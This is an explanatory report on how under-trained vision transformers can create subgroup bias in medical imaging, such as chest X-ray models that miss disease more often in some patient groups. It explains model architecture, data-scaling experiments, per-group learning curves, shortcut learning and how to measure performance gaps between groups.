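# Subgroup bias from under-trained vision transformers in medical imaging, and how to detect it before clinical use

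## What is a vision transformer, and what does it mean to under-train one?

Subgroup bias in medical imaging is a difference, intended or not, in how well a computer model reads scans from different groups of patients or images, such as women and men, younger and older people, or X-rays taken on different makers' machines. A model can do well on average and still miss disease more often in one subgroup. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "bias" in this sense, for any difference in performance against or in favour of a subpopulation.

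Many of the newest imaging models are vision transformers (ViTs), neural networks that cut an image into patches and learn how every patch bears on every other. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), a team at Google, introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, using ordinary photographs. Radiology has since taken it up. Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology*, reviewed 67 studies of large, general-purpose radiology models and counted transformers in 53 of them. Only 8 used a purely convolutional network (CNN), the older design. (Most of the reviewers work for an imaging company, Quibim.)

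ViTs usually need more training data than CNNs, but less is often available in medicine. When data, labels or computing time run short, the model's accuracy may suffer more for some patients than for others.

### One chest X-ray, from pixels to a score

A digital chest X-ray is a grid of brightness values. Developers usually shrink it, often to 224 × 224 pixels, before giving it to a network. A vision transformer then divides the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels each. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches of side P, gives N = HW/P² patches. Here that is 50,176/256 = 196 patches, in 14 rows and 14 columns.

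Each patch of a grey image holds 256 numbers. The network multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights to produce a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The length is 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three main sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built. The network then adds a learned vector, the position embedding, which marks where the patch was in the image. Without position embeddings, the X-ray and a random shuffle of its 196 patches would give the same score. The network also puts an extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch vectors to gather information about the whole image, so 197 vectors enter the main part of the network.

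There they meet self-attention, the operation that lets patches exchange information. From each vector the network computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update one patch, it multiplies that patch's query with every key, entry by entry, and adds up each set of products. This gives 197 numbers, one for each vector in the sequence. The network scales them down and passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The update for the patch is the average of all 197 values under those weights. In symbols:

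A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and d is the length of each query. Row 40 of A holds the weight that the 40th vector gives to each of the others.

This is useful for detecting an enlarged heart, for example. The sign is the heart's width relative to the chest's, so the relevant patches lie far apart. Self-attention can connect the heart's left edge to its right edge in the first layer.

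In each of its 12 layers, ViT-Base runs 12 of these calculations in parallel, then passes each vector separately through a small ordinary network. *Transformers in Medical Imaging*, a survey by Shamshad, Khan and colleagues (2022), points out that the computation required grows with the square of the number of patches. Doubling the side of the X-ray to 448 pixels gives 784 patches and about sixteen times as many attention weights, which is one reason developers shrink images and accept some loss of fine detail.

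After the last layer, the network multiplies the class token's vector by one more set of weights to produce a number for each disease on the list. A final function converts each number to a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.83 for pneumonia. The score isn't necessarily a true probability, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that 83 of every 100 patients with this score have pneumonia.

### What a convolutional network has built in

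A CNN starts from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain the mechanism for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. The network slides a small grid of weights, typically 3 × 3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. Because every position uses the same nine weights, a detector for a sharp edge, for example, works across the whole image once the network has learned it in one place. Other layers shrink the output between these steps, so each later layer covers a larger part of the image.

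This order, local first and the whole image later, is fixed before training begins. A ViT has almost none of this built-in structure. Its position embeddings initially contain no information about two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from examples that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

A ViT trained on too few images may never learn to attend locally. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far across the image each attention calculation reaches. In ViTs trained on about 300 million photographs, the lowest layers mixed short-range and long-range attention. In large ViTs trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the lowest layers had not learned to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate. The missing local attention may explain the lower accuracy, but the comparison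 cannot prove that it does, and it involved no medical images.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and foundation models

Few hospitals have millions of labelled scans, so developers usually train in two stages. The first stage, pre-training, uses a large general collection of images and often needs no labels. In *Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget*, Cortina Uribe, Poulsen and colleagues (2026) hid 60% of each CT scan from their ViTs and trained them to fill in the missing parts. A network has to learn something about anatomy to do this well.

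In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer replaces the output layer with one for the clinical labels and continues training on scans with those labels. This training may update all the weights or only some. Linear probing, which *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) treats as an alternative to fine-tuning, keeps the pre-trained network frozen and trains only a simple classifier on top of it.

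A foundation model is a large pre-trained model meant to be adapted to many tasks. *From Adults to Children* (2026) lists several for chest X-rays, including RAD-DINO, RayDINO and EVA-X, which learn from images alone, and CheXzero, which learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. *MedDChest* (2025) describes another, a ViT pre-trained from scratch on more than 1.2 million medical images.

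A buyer who hears "foundation model" learns very little about how much training the model has had. Vergara-Richart and colleagues found no consistent definition of the term in the literature, and the models in their review range from under 10 million adjustable weights to about 1.2 billion. One study used just 320 MRI scans, starting from a network that others had pre-trained.

### Four ways to under-train a model

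The word "undertrained" has a narrower meaning in language modelling. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the large models of the day had been trained on too little text for their size. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on four times as much data, outperformed one with 280 billion. In medical imaging, training can fall short at more points, and four of them matter here.

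A model may have too little pre-training data, and an amount that is enough for one model can be too little for a larger one. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, ViT-Large did worse than the smaller ViT-Base. The larger models showed their full benefit only with 303 million images.

Training may also stop too soon. An epoch is one pass through the whole training collection, and each one takes computing time. Cortina Uribe and colleagues stopped at 100 epochs because that suited their budget. They also saved copies of the model during training and fine-tuned every tenth one. The later copies were generally better at spotting feeding tubes in the scans, though all the copies came from a single pre-training run. Computing time and data can partly substitute for each other. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *How to train your ViT?*,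 which used photographs, that more computation, combined with altered copies of the training images and other guards against memorising, could match the effect of ten times more data.

A model can also be under-trained because it has too few labelled scans. A hospital may start from a well pre-trained model but have only a few hundred scans on which an expert has marked the disease in question. The clinical stage of training is then inadequate, despite adequate general training.

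Finally, a large dataset may still include few patients from one group. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that American Indian and Alaska Native patients make up only 0.29% of MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of 371,858 chest X-rays. A model trained on such data can be well trained for most patients but under-trained for this group, and its average score will barely reflect the difference. However, a small share is only a warning sign. For most of the groups it studied, *CheXclusion* found no significant link between a group's share of the cases and how far the model favoured or disfavoured it.

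### Under-trained and overfitted at once

Under-training describes what went into a model, while overfitting and underfitting describe the result. An overfitted model has learned accidental features of its training images, such as the lettering on one hospital's films, and does badly on new ones. An underfitted model performs poorly even on the training data, as *Advances in Using MRI to Estimate the Risk of Future Outcomes* notes. Developers tell overfitting from underfitting by comparing errors on the training images with errors on images they held back.

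An under-trained model is usually underfitted if training stopped too early, but often overfitted if it had too few images to learn from. ViT-Base has 86 million adjustable weights, and if a developer fine-tunes all of them on 500 labelled X-rays, the network can memorise every one. Suppose it then labels 99% of those 500 correctly but only 75% of new X-rays. The drop in accuracy means it is overfitted. It is also under-trained, because the 500 X-rays were not varied enough for it to learn what the disease looks like in general.

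Experiments on photographs support this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs and CNNs that needed similar amounts of computation on random subsets of one large collection. The ViTs overfitted more than the CNNs on the smaller subsets. One ViT did much worse than its CNN counterpart with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. *Locality Guidance for Improving Vision Transformers on Tiny Datasets* (2022) reports that, with far fewer images, a transformer fitted its training images faster than a CNN but still scored lower on the test.

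Extra passes through the data help a model whose training stopped too soon, but they can make things worse for one that has already memorised a small collection of images. That model needs more images, better pre-training or stronger guards against memorising.

### Measuring who is served worse

To turn a model's score into a yes or no, someone must set a decision threshold, the score above which the model reports disease. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the model flags more patients of both kinds.

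A threshold of 0.5 is common, as *G4 & the balanced metric family* notes, but arbitrary. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on a separate set of images. *CheXclusion* instead balanced how often the model catches disease against how often it is right when it reports disease. Either choice can shift the gap between groups without any change to the model.

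AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance across all thresholds, so there is no need to choose one. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) warn radiologists in *ESR Essentials* that a change in AUROC has little direct clinical meaning.

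The underdiagnosis rate, which relates more directly to patient care, is the share of ill patients whom the model labels as having no finding. Yang and colleagues also use the term for single diseases, such as the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model fails to flag for it. The two measures can differ because a model may miss a patient's pneumonia but report fluid around the lungs, which counts as underdiagnosis only in the single-disease sense.

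All of these measures can be calculated separately for each subgroup. The subgroup gap is the difference between the best and worst subgroup scores, and worst-group performance is the worst score itself. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for fairness in medical imaging, uses both, measured by AUROC. But for attributes with more than two groups, *CheXclusion* measures each group's distance from the median group, so its figures are not directly comparable with a best-minus-worst gap.

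The counts below are invented. They describe one model, at one threshold, reading X-rays from 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Ill, and flagged | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Ill, and missed | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Healthy, and cleared | 684 | 174 | 858 |
| Healthy, but flagged | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 84% |
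| Specificity | 95.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 10% | 40% | 16% |

Overall accuracy is 94.2%, and accuracy differs by only 1.5 percentage points between the groups. Both figures mostly reflect how well the model clears healthy people, who make up most of the patients. A program that called everybody healthy would be 90% accurate. Among ill patients, however, the subgroup gap in sensitivity is 30 points, and the worst-group sensitivity is 60%. Group B accounts for a fifth of the patients but half of the missed disease.

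Group B also has proportionally fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues likewise found in real chest X-rays that groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. They took this as evidence that the models were biased towards calling those patients healthy, since random error alone would have increased both kinds of mistake.

AUROC can miss a bias like this. Suppose the model scores everyone in Group B, ill or healthy, 0.2 lower than a comparable patient in Group A. The ranking within Group B stays the same, so its AUROC does too. But an ill patient who would have scored 0.6 now scores 0.4, and at a threshold of 0.5 the model classifies that patient as healthy.

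If the clinic uses the model to sort its queue, an ill patient whom the model wrongly calls healthy gets lower priority and waits longer to see a clinician. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider this potentially worse than getting the wrong diagnosis, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still gets care, and a clinician can use other symptoms to catch the mistake. In the invented clinic, the model wrongly calls 8 of the 20 ill patients in Group B healthy. If it missed ill patients at the same rate as in Group A, that number would be 2.

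## How much data and compute does a vision transformer need on medical images?

The number of medical images a ViT needs depends mostly on its starting weights. A ViT pretrained on photographs can match a CNN with a few thousand medical images, while one trained from random weights can perform worse than a CNN even with hundreds of thousands. The number also depends on the task and on how large an improvement someone would consider worthwhile.

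### The original result, on photographs

ViTs became known for needing a lot of data after Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained them on three collections of photographs and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. ViT-Large was 76.5% accurate after pre-training on ImageNet's own 1.3 million photographs, and CNNs did better. Its accuracy rose to 85.2% with 14 million photographs and 87.1% with 303 million, by which point ViTs had overtaken the CNNs. The largest ViT, tuned for its best result, reached 88.6%, compared with 87.5% for a large CNN pre-trained on the same 303 million photographs.

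That ViT also needed less computation than the CNN, about 2,500 core-days against 9,900 (a core-day is one core of a Google TPU chip running for one day). In a more controlled comparison, ViTs reached the same accuracy as CNNs with a quarter to half of the computation. So the original ViTs needed more data than CNNs, but with enough data they took less computation to train.

Some of the improvement across the three collections, however, may come from longer training rather than more data. The ViTs made 300 passes through the smallest collection, or about 390 million image viewings, while ViT-Large made 14 passes through the largest, or about 4.2 billion. On the largest collection, going from 7 passes to 14 raised ViT-Large's accuracy from 86.3% to 87.1%.

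Pre-training on 303 million photographs instead of 14 million improved ViT-Large only slightly on two medical tests, each with 1,000 labelled training images. Its accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.6% at spotting cancer in lymph-node tissue, and from 75.3% to 77.1% at grading eye disease. On a test of counting objects, it rose from 70.3% to 86.4%.

### Medical images, with and without pre-training

Few medical collections come close to 14 million images, so it was unclear whether ViTs would be useful in medicine. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues compared a standard CNN, ResNet50, with DeiT-S, a ViT of similar size, on three medical datasets in *Is it Time to Replace CNNs with Transformers for Medical Images?* (2021). They extended the comparison to five datasets in *Pretrained ViTs Yield Versatile Representations For Medical Images* (2023). Each model started from random weights, from weights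 learned on ImageNet, or from ImageNet weights further pre-trained on the medical images without their labels. All the models then trained on the labelled medical images.

Each cell below gives the CNN's score first and the ViT's second. All are medians of five runs, and higher is better.

| Dataset (images) | Measure | Random start | ImageNet start | ImageNet plus unlabelled medical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
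| Retinal photographs (3,662) | Kappa | 0.849 / 0.687 | 0.893 / 0.896 | 0.894 / 0.896 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | AUROC | 0.916 / 0.906 | 0.954 / 0.949 | 0.955 / 0.956 |
| Skin lesions (25,331) | Recall | 0.660 / 0.579 | 0.810 / 0.844 | 0.833 / 0.853 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | AUROC | 0.796 / 0.762 | 0.801 / 0.794 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| Lymph-node tissue (327,680) | AUROC | 0.943 / 0.921 | 0.960 / 0.964 | 0.962 / 0.976 |

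(Kappa measures agreement with the experts' grades beyond what chance would produce. Recall here is sensitivity averaged over the types of lesion.)

The CNN outperformed the ViT on all five datasets when both started from random weights. Starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights removed most of the difference. On the retinal photographs, pretraining raised the ViT's score by 0.209 and the CNN's by only 0.044. With pretraining, about 2,560 training images were enough for the ViT to match the CNN.

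Matsoukas and colleagues suggest that the gap between ViTs and CNNs trained from random initialization shrinks as datasets grow. Their results support this only weakly, because the performance measures differ between datasets. Among the three datasets scored by AUROC, the smallest has the narrowest gap. The comparison may also understate how well ViTs can perform from random initialization, since the team tuned most training settings for CNNs and reused them for ViTs, adjusting only the initial learning rate for each model type.

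Pre-training may not always make ViTs and CNNs equally accurate. In *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of models on 12 datasets of 780 to 236,386 images. When they updated all of a model's weights, CNNs ranked among the five most accurate models more often than ViTs did, whatever the pre-training. With linear probing, which keeps the weights frozen, ViTs did better, especially those pre-trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels. These rankings don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. Still, a developer who plans to fine-tune every weight on a small dataset has reason to try a CNN as well.

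### From 30,000 chest X-rays to 3.5 million

Developers now often start from a model that others have pre-trained on medical images, so they need to know how much further training is worthwhile. The most direct evidence comes from *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, continued pre-training two publicly available models on Mayo Clinic X-rays.

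RAD-DINO was a ViT-Base that had learned from about 840,000 chest X-rays. MedImageInsight (MI2), a transformer about four times as large, had learned to match images with reports or labels, using some 500,000 chest X-rays and 3.3 million other medical images. The team trained each model on sets of 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million X-rays, with each set containing all the smaller ones. They then froze the models and trained new classifiers on top, always with the same number of labelled images.

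At each dataset size, both models trained for the same length of time on the same 32 processors, so the experiment compares the two methods fairly. But training time grew with the data, from about 20 minutes for 30,000 images to 41 hours for 3.5 million. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more images from the effect of more computation.

Most scores below are AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), in percent. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the finding, and AUPRC summarises it across all levels of sensitivity. The two rows on written reports use F1, which also combines precision and sensitivity. The MI2 scores are for the version that learned from reports alone.

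| Task | Images needed to beat the starting model | MI2, at the start and after 3.5 million | RAD-DINO, at the start and after 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings on Mayo X-rays, average | 100,000 | 50.3 → 52.8 | 49.6 → 50.4 |
| Rib fracture on Mayo X-rays | MI2: 30,000; RAD-DINO: 100,000 | 45.1 → 51.8 | 42.8 → 46.1 |
| Findings in written reports (F1) | 1 million | 51.0 → 52.4 | 50.1 → 51.1 |
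| Misplaced tubes in written reports (F1) | MI2: over 1 million; RAD-DINO: 100,000 | 29.8 → 33.2 | 30.2 → 41.3 |
| Findings on an outside dataset, average | MI2: over 100,000; RAD-DINO: worse at 3.5 million | 52.0 → 58.9 | 60.2 → 57.7 |

The figure of 30,000 images applies to MI2 and to particular tasks such as rib fracture, and it counts only the images used for the extra pre-training. The team trained the classifier on top of the pre-trained model with about 1.5 million labelled X-rays, so a hospital with only 30,000 X-rays could not repeat the experiment as run.

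For the average over all findings, the scores rose steadily but slowly. Ilse and colleagues fitted a power law to them:

score = α × (number of images)ᵏ

The exponent k was 0.012 for MI2 and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. With k = 0.012, ten times more images multiply the score by 10^0.012, or about 1.028, which would raise a score of 50 to 51.4. If the curve continued unchanged, a thousand times more images, 3.5 billion in all, would raise MI2 from 52.8 to only about 57. The team warns that such curves often bend outside the measured range.

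The gains levelled off sooner on other tasks. The score for spotting misplaced tubes flattened quickly, probably because only about 12% of the tubes in the data were misplaced. MI2 also levelled off earlier than RAD-DINO at detecting whether a tube was present. Adding tube labels to MI2's pre-training let it beat its starting point with about 50,000 images instead of 100,000.

More training also made some results worse. After training on 3.5 million Mayo X-rays, RAD-DINO's score for a raised diaphragm fell from 41.7 to 40.1. Its average on VinDr, a public dataset from outside Mayo, fell by 2.5 points. The team suspects that the model lost some of what it had learned earlier as it adapted to Mayo's images. The VinDr test has only about 900 images, but the result suggests that adding more data from a single institution may not improve a model.

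### A much cheaper recipe

Work on eye scans suggests that a good medical model can need far fewer images than the millions the Mayo experiment might imply. In 2025, Justin Engelmann and Miguel Bernabeu trained RETFound-Green, a foundation model for photographs of the retina, on 75,000 images. That was half as many as an earlier retinal model used, and training took 400 times less computation. They reported that it did not do systematically worse than its predecessors.

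The result means that low resource use alone is poor evidence of under-training. But the training task had also changed, so a developer can't assume that an existing recipe would work as well with 400 times fewer resources. Retinal photographs are also much more alike than the X-rays of a large hospital, so the savings may not carry over. Comparable scores across a set of tasks don't show whether the model performed equally well for every group of patients.

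### What radiology models report about their training

To compare a model with these experiments, a buyer needs to know its starting weights, data and computation, but published papers often leave out some of this. Vergara-Richart and colleagues reviewed 67 studies, of which only 41 gave the number of adjustable weights, with a median of 214 million. About four in five described the hardware, with 21 using a single graphics processor and 33 using several, usually two to eight.

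The hardware entries in the review typically give the type and number of processors, such as eight A100s, but not how long they ran. A job that runs for a month on eight processors therefore has the same entry as one that runs for a day, despite using thirty times as much computation.

Dataset sizes are also hard to compare. Among 34 models whose developers counted whole scans, 15 had fewer than 10,000, 17 had between 10,000 and 100,000, and two had more. Other developers counted slices, the flat images that make up a three-dimensional scan. One heart model with 21 million weights trained on 36 million MRI slices, while the largest model in the review trained on 160,000 CT scans. One CT scan can contain hundreds of slices, so these two datasets may be closer in size than the counts suggest. Readers can't tell from either count how many different patients the images came from, or how many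 of those patients belonged to any one group.

### What counts as enough

A model has had enough data and training when more of either would not meaningfully improve the result that matters. The number of images this takes varies. A small ViT trained from random weights still performed worse than a comparable CNN after training on 327,680 tissue images. With ImageNet weights, a ViT matched a CNN after training on a few thousand retinal photographs. A model already trained on hundreds of thousands of X-rays needed from 30,000 to over a million more images for a measurable gain, depending on the task.

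These thresholds also reflect different standards, such as matching a CNN or beating the starting model. A model can meet both and still miss too much disease for clinical use.

A model's average score can level off while its performance on one group is still improving. Suppose a group accounts for 5% of the ill patients, and more training would raise the model's sensitivity for them from 60% to 70%. That gain would raise overall sensitivity by only half a percentage point, so a developer looking at the overall curve could reasonably decide that training was complete.

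The Mayo models still performed differently across subgroups after training on 3.5 million X-rays. Ilse and colleagues found that average AUPRC for findings was 3% lower for non-White patients, who made up 13% of the test set, than for White patients. It was 5% lower in the two youngest age groups, which were also among the smallest. Scores were also 5% lower for outpatients than for inpatients, even though outpatients made up 40% of patients, so a small share of the data can't fully explain the differences.

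Some of these differences may come from the metric, AUPRC, which tends to be lower where a disease is rarer, even if the model separates ill from healthy patients equally well. Younger people and outpatients probably have fewer findings on their X-rays, which would lower their scores. The team compared subgroups only for the original models and those trained on all 3.5 million images, so we can't tell from this experiment whether scores for non-White patients had levelled off or were still rising at 3.5 million.

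## Why would too little training hurt some patients more than others?

Each patient group has its own learning curve, a plot of error against the number of training examples, so one group's score can keep rising after the average has levelled off. A group with few images may still be on the early, steep part of its curve when a larger group has reached the flat part. Too little training can also make a model depend more on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. The model then does worse for patients whose scans lack the shortcut.

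### A learning curve for each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for these curves. If a training set has n images, of which n_g come from group g, then

error for group g ≈ σ² / (n_g)^p + τ² / n^q + δ

The σ² term shrinks as the training set gains images from the group itself, and the τ² term shrinks as it gains images from any group. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. σ², τ² and δ can all differ between groups. The exponents p and q set how quickly the error falls.

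The formula separates a group's own images from everyone else's because a model can learn some things from any patient but others only from that group. Rolf and colleagues illustrate this with two groups that have the same relationship between features and outcome but different baselines. Examples from either group help estimate the relationship, but only a group's own examples can establish its baseline. By analogy, a model might learn from all patients what fluid around the lungs looks like, but learn the normal proportions of a child's chest only from children.

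Here is an invented example, with σ² = 2, τ² = 1, both exponents equal to ½ and a floor of 0.05 for everyone:

error = 2/√(group count) + 1/√(total) + 0.05

Group A supplies 90% of the images and Group B supplies 10%. With 1,000 images, Group A has 900 and Group B has 100, so the first part is 2/30 = 0.067 for Group A and 2/10 = 0.2 for Group B. The other two parts, 0.032 and 0.05, are the same for both groups. The average below assumes that the clinic's patients are also split 90/10.

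| Training images | Group A error | Group B error | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.8% | 28.2% | 16.2% | 13.3 points |
| 10,000 | 8.1% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 4.2 points |
| 100,000 | 6.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 1.3 points |

Subtracting one group's error from the other's cancels the shared parts and leaves a gap of about 4.2/√n. Training on ten times as many images therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of about 3.2, and halving the dataset widens it by a factor of 1.4. At 1,000 images, Group B's error is nearly twice Group A's, but the average error is only 1.4 points above Group A's.

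Suppose that Group B's floor is 0.08 instead of 0.05, perhaps because its labels are less accurate or because the disease is harder to see on its scans. The gaps become 16.3, 7.2 and 4.3 points, and no amount of data brings them below 3. Rolf and colleagues similarly argue that, in real systems, collecting more data is unlikely to help if the problem is what the data measure. A single measurement can't separate the two causes. At 10,000 images, the shortage of images accounts for 4.2 points of the gap and the floor for 3, but an auditor would see only the total of 7.2.

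The formula also implies that, if σ is the same for every group, the training mix with the lowest average error gives small groups at least their share of the population, and usually more. In the invented example with equal floors and 1,000 images, that mix contains 188 images from Group B instead of 100. The average error falls only from 16.2% to 15.9%, while the gap falls from 13.3 points to 7.6.

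### How well the formula fits real data

Rolf and colleagues fitted the curves to five datasets. The one medical dataset contained skin-lesion photographs, which they grouped by whether the patient was 55 or older. They trained a small CNN to tell malignant lesions from benign ones and measured error as 1 minus AUROC.

The fitted error for older patients depended almost entirely on the number of skin images from older patients, while the younger group benefited from the total number of images. The older group's exponent was 0.20, so halving its error would take 2^(1/0.20), or 32, times as many images of older patients, compared with four times as many for the σ² part of the invented example.

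The average again hid much of this. It worsened sharply when older patients made up less than a fifth of the training images, but it changed little across the middle range of mixes, even though the errors of individual groups could vary considerably there.

The fitted exponents are less certain than the overall shape of the curve. Rolf and colleagues had to let the exponents differ between groups, and they warn that quite different values can fit the same data.

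They counted only the images used to train for the task, so the formula doesn't cover pre-training or the number of passes through the data. They also didn't fit it to a ViT. Under the formula, though, a data-hungry network might be at more risk because the gap from unequal counts is proportional to σ². For example, if σ² were 4 for a ViT starting from random weights and 2 for a CNN, the gap at 1,000 images would be 26.7 points for the ViT and 13.3 for the CNN. Good pre-training should lower σ² and narrow the gap. Only experiments that cut a medical model's training can test this prediction directly.

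### Shortcuts and the patients who lack them

CXR-14, a public collection of chest X-rays, contains a well-known shortcut. Most of its images of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, also show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) explains that the drain is a result of treatment, not a sign of the disease. A model that relies on drains can score well on average but miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites another kind of shortcut, in COVID-19 classifiers that had learned artefacts of how each hospital took its images.

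Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' theorem to show how a shortcut enters a prediction. Applied to the drain, their formula becomes

P(disease | scan) = P(disease) × (evidence from the lungs) × P(drain | disease, lungs) / P(drain | lungs)

If drains were equally common in ill and healthy patients with similar-looking lungs, the last ratio would be 1 and the drain would have no effect. Suppose that, in a group of training X-rays with similar-looking lungs, 30% come from patients with pneumothorax. Drains appear in 60% of those patients' images but in only 20% of the whole group. A drain then multiplies the probability of pneumothorax by 0.6/0.2 = 3, to 90%. Having no drain multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, to 15%, so an untreated patient's score is half what the lungs alone would justify.

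Even a model that had learned the training data perfectly would use the drain, because the drain is informative in those data. Under-training can make this reliance worse, since a model that is less able to interpret the lungs gets more of its usable information from the drain. The few images of pneumothorax without a drain could correct this, but a weak model may simply memorise them.

A model can also encode a patient's race or sex without using it as a shortcut. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026) kept RAD-DINO frozen and trained several kinds of small classifier on its features to detect eight findings. The best classifier overall encoded race most strongly, but better overall performance did not consistently reduce the gaps between groups. Features from the network's early layers encoded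 race most weakly but produced the largest gaps, possibly because they also carry the poorest information about disease.

### What pre-training did for rare birds

The clearest evidence that more pre-training can weaken a shortcut comes from bird images. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. Only 56 show a waterbird on land.

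The team fine-tuned ViTs and CNNs pretrained on either ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million photographs, or ImageNet-21k, with about 13 million. They measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background. Each cell below gives the average accuracy, then the worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Model (adjustable weights) | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | Pre-trained on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (86 million) | 96.8 / 89.3 | 85.9 / 44.6 |
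| ViT-S/16 (22 million) | 96.3 / 85.5 | 84.5 / 46.7 |
| Large CNN (211 million) | 94.9 / 80.5 | 87.0 / 60.3 |
| Small CNN (24 million) | 92.1 / 75.1 | 86.3 / 63.5 |

With less pre-training, ViT-B/16's average accuracy fell by 11 points, but its worst-group accuracy fell by 45 points, to 44.6%. That is below the 50% expected from random guessing, which would make sense if relying on the background often led to the wrong answer. The large CNN's worst-group accuracy fell by 20 points. With the smaller pre-training dataset, the two models' average accuracy differed by only about 1 point, but their worst-group accuracy differed by 16 points.

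After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, both ViTs in the table and both CNNs classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but their worst-group accuracy on new images ranged from 75.1% to 89.3%. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the better models generalised better from the training images that contradicted the shortcut. They also put the same bird on both kinds of background. When ViT-B/16 had classified the first image correctly, it gave the same answer for the second in 93.9% of pairs after pre-training on the larger dataset, and in 71.9% after pre-training on the smaller one.

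The size of the collection may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets of ViTs also had different data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) during pre-training. Izmailov and colleagues also point out that the larger ImageNet collection has many of the Waterbirds species among its categories, so the models pre-trained on it had already been trained to tell these birds apart. A CNN pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k could also reach 88.2% in its worst group when the team trained a new final layer on balanced data, without fine-tuning its features.

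The bird experiment supports the general idea that good features reduce dependence on a shortcut. But a hospital can't use it to estimate how much a larger collection of photographs would help with X-rays, because internet photographs include many birds and few labelled cases of pneumothorax.

### Are transformers at more risk than CNNs?

CNNs have both problems too. The separate learning curves that Rolf and colleagues found for skin lesions came from a CNN, and *A systematic study of race and sex bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2022) found significant race bias in CNNs trained on unbalanced data to outline the heart on MRI scans. It is still uncertain whether the same shortage of training harms a transformer more than a CNN.

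In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues compared a ViT-B with a ResNet-50 CNN on bird photographs, using different pre-trained weights. After pre-training on labelled ImageNet-1k photographs, the ViT's accuracy in its worst group was 49.4%, and the CNN's was 67.0%. When both were pre-trained on the same photographs without labels, using DINO, the scores were 63.9% and 72.9%. The ViT still trailed, but the gap shrank from 17.6 to 9.0 percentage points, so the pre-training method matters as well as the number of images.

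The ViT's lead after extensive pre-training in the Ghosal experiment may only reflect the CNNs it was compared with. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.9% from ConvNeXt, a more modern CNN pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection, nearly the same as ViT-B/16's 89.3%. They trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 40 on chest X-rays, among other tasks, and saw no qualitative difference between ViTs and CNNs. Models with better average performance generally did better in the worst group, whatever their design. But in *Spawrious* (2023), another test built around shortcuts, a ViT-B/16 did worse than two ordinary CNNs even after pre-training on the larger collection.

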